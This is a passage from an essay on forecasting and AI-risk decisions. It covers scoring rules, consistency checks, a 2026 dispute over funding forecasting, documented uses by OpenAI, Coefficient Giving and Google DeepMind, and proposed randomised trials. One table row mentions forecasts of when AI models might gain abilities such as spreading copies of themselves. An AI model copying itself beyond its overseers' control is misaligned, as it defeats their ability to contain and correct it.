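With rare harms, this incentive favours needless caution. Suppose a filter costs 1, an attack costs 5, and the chance of an attack is 15% without the filter and zero with it. The agency should leave the filter out, because its expected loss without it is 0.75, less than the filter costs. An honest forecaster then has an expected score of 0.1275. If she instead says 25% without the filter and 0% with it, the agency requires the filter, no attack follows, and she gets a perfect score of 0. She could do this for years and keep a perfect record, while the agency pays for filters that aren't worth their cost.

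Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score can guarantee honesty if there is no limit on how decisions may respond to forecasts. But when the user takes the option that looks best, organisers can set the forecaster's penalty equal to the user's loss. Counting the damage from an attack as 1, honesty then gives her a lower expected penalty (0.15) than misreporting to make the agency require the filter (0.20).

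Like other scores based on a single threshold, this penalty gives the forecaster no reason to say 15% instead of 3%. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score with a weight smaller than the gap in expected loss between the options, which is 0.05 here. With a weight just below 0.05, an honest forecaster expects a total penalty of about 0.156, still less than 0.20. If the Brier score had a weight of 1, her expected penalty for honesty would be 0.278, and she would again do better by misleading the agency. This remedy's weakness is that the organiser must know the smallest plausible gap in advance, although the gap is much of what she is asking the forecaster to find out.

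If the agency makes the same decision many times, it can estimate q(1 − q) from the results and subtract it from the score. That removes the reward for steering the agency towards predictable options. But the score still doesn't penalize a false forecast about an option the agency never chooses.

An agency can discourage false forecasts by leaving some decisions to chance. Suppose it follows the forecast 90% of the time and does the opposite in a random 10% of cases. A method by Chen and colleagues divides each score by the probability that the agency would choose that option, so scores on the less favoured option are multiplied by ten. On average, both options then carry equal weight, whichever the agency prefers, and the forecaster does best by being honest about both. The drawback is that the agency does what it believes is wrong in one case in ten. That may be acceptable for filters on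 ordinary models, but hardly for a decision that could lead to mass deaths.

Asking for a forecast under each option works only if the forecasts affect the outcome through the agency's choice and in no other way. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify. A published 60% forecast might also lead hospitals to protect themselves, or give criminals the idea of attacking.

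### Checking forecasts for consistency

Organisers can find some mistakes without waiting for the outcome. The chance of a war in the next three years can't be lower than the chance of one in the first year, and the chance of a war anywhere can't be lower than the chance of one in a particular region. People often break such rules, especially with small probabilities.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 but only 4% by 2100. Changing both forecasts to 7% would improve her total Brier score whatever happens:

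| Outcome | Score for 10% and 4% | Score for 7% and 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.7316 | 1.7298 |
| Catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 | 0.9316 | 0.8698 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 0.0116 | 0.0098 |

Consistency checks can also reveal preferences mixed into people's forecasts or advice. Karger and colleagues suggest describing a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system to forecasters first as an existing programme and then as a new proposal. If forecasters rate it higher when it is described as existing, they may be favouring the status quo over whatever would save the most lives.

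Contradictions can also be a starting point for discussion. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests that two people who disagree about a distant event should each break it down into smaller questions and then answer the other's. They may find they agree about the facts but disagree about how much each one matters.

Still, a forecaster who fails a consistency check learns only that at least one of her numbers is wrong. She could fix the contradiction about AI catastrophe by raising the 2100 forecast to 10% or by lowering the 2050 forecast to 4%. A government with a 5% threshold for action would act after the first change but not the second. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% could each belong to a consistent set of forecasts, and so could a forecast of zero for every disaster.

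## Has more accurate forecasting led to better decisions about AI?

There is little public evidence that it has. In a few published cases, a developer or a funder considered forecasts when making a decision about AI, but none includes a check on whether this improved the decision.

An accurate forecast has no decision value if nobody acts on it. In the earlier example of 100 AI models, an agency that followed forecaster B would save 10 compared with requiring no filters. If it followed B's advice on only one model in five, it would save 2 on average. Following the advice twice as often would double that saving to 4, but replacing B with someone who knew every true chance would add nothing, because B's forecasts already lead to the best decisions.

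### The 2026 dispute over funding

In spring 2026 the funding platform Manifund ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how forecasting could lead to better decisions. The most discussed entry argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. It came from a forecaster who had been ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and said he couldn't point to a decision it had demonstrably improved, but could point to hens that no longer live in cages and deaths that malaria nets had prevented. He also argued that if forecasts were so useful, donors would mostly pay for forecasts on important questions, but they had mostly funded platforms and tools.

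The contest's judge, who helped to create Manifold, disagreed with him about funding. But when announcing the winners in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the judge conceded that "it sure doesn't seem like we're using them to make better decisions". The judge also thought the essay came too late, because the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March. But the closure doesn't show that Coefficient Giving considers forecasting a failure, because it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

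Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts had influenced important decisions but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials. He also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and other reports for policymakers. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish statistics, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

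When a commenter objected that it isn't enough to say forecasts informed a policy, Rosenberg agreed. He said the institute shows its case studies to its funders, who assess their value. That is better than no check, but funders have some interest in finding that they spent their money well, and nobody else can examine the evidence. The essay's author offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the evidence and said it might change his mind. Citations are public, but they show only that someone used the research in a report, and the report's readers might have made the same decisions without the research.

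Another defence was that forecasting contests reveal talented people. A lawyer who was one of the best forecasters on Metaculus said that this record had led to work with the research group Epoch AI on how fast robot production could grow. The essay's author suspected that such people would have done well anyway. If contests do find talent, ranking forecasters by accuracy could be valuable even when nobody uses their forecasts.

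Some practitioners think the main obstacle to better decisions is something other than forecast accuracy. The director of the forecasting organisation Swift Centre, who formerly worked at the British Treasury, says forecasters give officials very precise answers to questions the officials haven't asked, while officials often don't know which risks to look at. Senior staff may also send advice back before it reaches a minister, for being too technical, if it contains a bare percentage. He thinks numbers are most useful when they show that two people in a meeting are 40 percentage points apart, which they might never notice if both said "likely".

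He adds that decision makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. This is reasonable when the threshold for acting is around 20%, because confusing 19% with 21% does little harm. But small differences matter when forecasting catastrophes. The superforecasters and the experts are less than three percentage points apart on the probability of extinction from AI, and that gap can determine whether a government acts.

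The founder of Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, gives a similar account. Over 20 years his two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He says clients cancelled contracts because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, sometimes to avoid admitting a mistake, but never because the predictions were inaccurate. Both men sell help with using forecasts, so they have a reason to blame the way organisations use forecasts. Clients that never acted on the forecasts would also have had little reason to complain about errors. Still, if these accounts are even roughly right, a forecaster's place in the ranking has often made no difference, because nobody acted on the forecasts.

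### Documented uses in decisions about AI

Readers can check three of the four cases below for themselves. The first comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied GPT-4. The second comes from a call for proposals by Coefficient Giving, and the third from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a Google DeepMind paper that includes forecasts from the Swift Centre.

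| User | What people forecast | Reported effect on a decision | Reported check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before releasing GPT-4 in 2023 | How the timing, publicity and method of sale would affect the pace of AI development | None | None |
| Coefficient Giving, for grants in 2023 and 2024 | AI test scores and the risk of catastrophe | Helped to justify $25 million in grants for new tests | None |
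| Google DeepMind, for a 2024 study of dangerous abilities | When AI models would gain abilities such as spreading copies of themselves | None | None |
| AI companies and governments that the Forecasting Research Institute advises | Biological and cyber risks from AI, and how far safeguards would reduce them | The institute says it affected important decisions | Only funders have seen the case studies |

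OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would intensify competition and lead other developers to lower their safety standards. It recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how different ways of releasing the model would affect this risk. According to OpenAI, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the release more quietly than GPT-3's would both reduce the risk. OpenAI gives this worry as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. It doesn't say whether the forecasts changed the date or the publicity.

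If OpenAI rejected the advice, its decision wasn't necessarily a bad one, because the forecasters estimated one benefit of waiting and OpenAI also had to consider the costs. The main comparison can't be scored, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only once. The forecasters' competition records showed that they could predict events, but not that they could predict how rival companies would respond to different versions of a launch. OpenAI described the method as experimental.

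Coefficient Giving's grants are the clearest public example of forecasts contributing to a decision. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament broadly agreed about how fast AI would improve on existing tests but disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe, so higher AI scores on those tests were unlikely to settle the disagreement. Coefficient Giving cited this finding in 2023 when it invited researchers to build tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. It wanted realistic tasks, including some that would take a human expert several hours. Sceptics should become more worried if agents did well on these tasks, and worried experts should relax for a while if agents did badly.

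Rosenberg says the funder told his institute that the tournament was part of the reason for the programme. The call for proposals partly supports this. But it cites the tournament in a footnote, alongside other complaints about existing tests, so the funder might have started the programme without the tournament.

Accuracy also contributed little to the benefit, because participants badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH and MMLU. More accurate forecasts with the same pattern of agreement would have led to the same conclusion.

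The essay's author suggested estimating how much a changed decision was worth and how far the forecasts had made the change more likely. Suppose the tournament made the $25 million programme 10 percentage points more likely, and that the money did 20% more good there than it would have done elsewhere. The tournament's contribution would then be worth

$25 million × 0.1 × 0.2 = $0.5 million.

Both percentages are invented, and the real ones could easily be several times higher or lower. To estimate the 20%, someone would have to find out whether the new tests changed experts' minds or governments' policies. The funder also considered whether such tests might do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

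Grant-makers at Coefficient Giving also use forecasts in their routine work, often predicting the results of their own grants to test and improve their judgement. They could compare these predictions with later results to see whether they had become more accurate, but they would need a further comparison to see whether they had also chosen better grants.

None of these cases shows whether a better-scoring forecast led to a better or worse decision about AI. To tell, someone would need to know how at least two forecasters had scored, which one the decision maker followed, and what would probably have happened if she had followed the other. Company and government files may hold such cases, but the published accounts don't include that information. The evidence for ranking reversals therefore still comes from mathematics and simulated users, such as the farmers in the frost study.

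### Accuracy records in arguments about AI risk

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk appeal to forecasters' records. Some cite the superforecasters' low estimates, and others cite Samotsvety's much higher ones. Neither group's record includes a resolved question about human extinction.

Even on nearer-term questions, forecasters with a good general record can do worse on AI. By early 2024, the Metaculus community had a worse Brier score on AI questions (0.182) than on all questions (about 0.11). The AI questions may have been harder, but someone who judged the site by its overall score would still have expected too much of its AI forecasts. Rosenberg says he has been disappointed by how poorly typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress. His institute is trying to identify the best AI forecasters through its expert panel.

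In the 2026 dispute, one commenter attributed to superforecasters a 1% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, called it absurdly low, and suggested that advice based on such views had made AI companies' safety policies worse. (The superforecasters' estimate for AI was actually 0.38%, and 1% was their estimate for all causes.) Rosenberg answered that the institute's advice had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

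His answer weakens the objection, because a low estimate of the chance of extinction needn't imply a low estimate of the chance of, for example, an engineered epidemic. But superforecasters and specialists could be wrong in the same direction, and outsiders can't see whether the advice made any company's policy stricter or looser. The commenter's suspicion is no better supported than the institute's claim of success.

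### What decision makers want besides a probability

At a conference in June 2026, Ezra Karger said that researchers often begin with the academic literature, and argued that they should begin with questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help answer them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He didn't think AI's growing skill was a reason to abandon human forecasting, but he wanted the field to concentrate on being useful.

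However, policymakers can't always supply the questions. The Swift Centre's director says that people who built AI forecasting tools for officials also discovered that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. A researcher may therefore need to start from the decision and work out with the officials what could change it, using methods like those in the section on choosing questions.

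Officials also want to know what they can do. Rosenberg reports that the forecasts decision makers find most helpful are often about policies, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, thinks some disasters are unavoidable and that officials succeed by reducing the harm, for example from 100,000 deaths to 4,000. An official with that aim needs to know which measures would save the most lives, and she can't learn that from a forecast of whether the disaster will happen.

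Reasons can change a decision even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose attacks follow 10% of AI model releases, and three advisers each put the risk from a new model at 18%. An agency with a 20% threshold would leave out the filter. But each adviser has roughly doubled the odds of an attack, from 0.11 to 0.22, on the basis of some evidence. If they all read the same leaked report, the agency should still believe 18%. If each relied on separate evidence that was independent of the others', it should multiply the odds by almost 2 three times:

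0.111 × 1.976³ = 0.857,

which is a probability of 46%. The agency should then require the filter, although no adviser put the risk above its threshold.

Tournaments leave little time for explaining reasons. They typically ask at least 30 questions, and spending ten hours on each of 40 questions would take ten full working weeks. Contestants usually do better to make a quick, sensible estimate on every question. An organiser who asks enough questions to rank contestants reliably therefore tends to get shallower research on the few questions that matter most to a decision maker.

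Companies that offer more than a probability seem to attract investors more easily. One of the contest's winning essays, quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, compares three start-ups. Aaru and Simile both sell simulations of human behavior, and Simile markets its product as a decision-making tool. Aaru raised $50 million in December 2025, and Simile raised $100 million two months later. Mantic, which sells briefings with probabilities, had raised $4 million. The difference suggests that investors see more demand for simulations, but it doesn't show that buyers make better decisions.

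An explanation can also persuade people of something false. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, attracted almost a million visitors within a few weeks of its publication in 2025. It helped readers picture each step, which a bare probability wouldn't have done. But each added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. Decision makers who ask for reasons still need some evidence of whether the people giving those reasons are usually right.

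### A trial that could settle the question

A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of the results of studies, said during the dispute that she knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, though she was working on one. For AI, such a trial might involve an agency that reviews many similar products. Before each review, officials would write down what they planned to do and what probability of harm would change their minds. A computer would then choose at random what they received:

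| Officials receive | What the researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| No forecast | How officials decide without help |
| A probability from the forecaster with the best Brier score | Whether an accurate forecast improves on no forecast |
| A probability from the forecaster whose past forecasts would have saved the agency most | Whether ranking by Brier score picks the less useful forecaster |
| The same forecaster's probability, with reasons and warning signs | Whether an explanation makes officials use the forecast better |

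The researchers would have to choose the forecasters by their accuracy on past questions and test them on new ones. Otherwise luck on the old questions would make the chosen forecasters look better than they are.

The difficulty is the number of decisions needed. In the earlier example, the agency loses an average of 0.5 per model if it follows A and 0.4 if it follows B. The variances of the losses are 2.25 and 1.04. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

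(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.25 + 1.04) / 0.1² = 2,580

decisions. That assumes officials always follow the forecast. If they followed it in only one case in five and otherwise required no filter, each group would need more than 80,000. No AI regulator makes that many comparable decisions.

A smaller trial could show whether forecasts change what officials do. If forecasts raised the share of models with a filter from 20% to 30%, about 290 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the increase. But the decisions wouldn't necessarily be better, since the extra filters might be on the wrong models.

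Researchers could measure the benefit more cheaply by having officials decide past cases whose outcomes they don't know. Each official could decide dozens of cases in a day, and the researchers could calculate the losses immediately. The main weakness is that nobody's career would depend on the answers. Officials who follow a forecast in an exercise may ignore one when following it would mean admitting a mistake, which is the obstacle the founder of Cultivate Labs describes.

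Some decisions about AI, such as whether to ban a type of system nationwide, happen only once, so a trial can't repeat them. For these, he suggests that leaders agree in advance on how a forecast will change what they do. If they also published the agreement, the forecast and the decision, outsiders could at least check whether leaders had followed the forecast.
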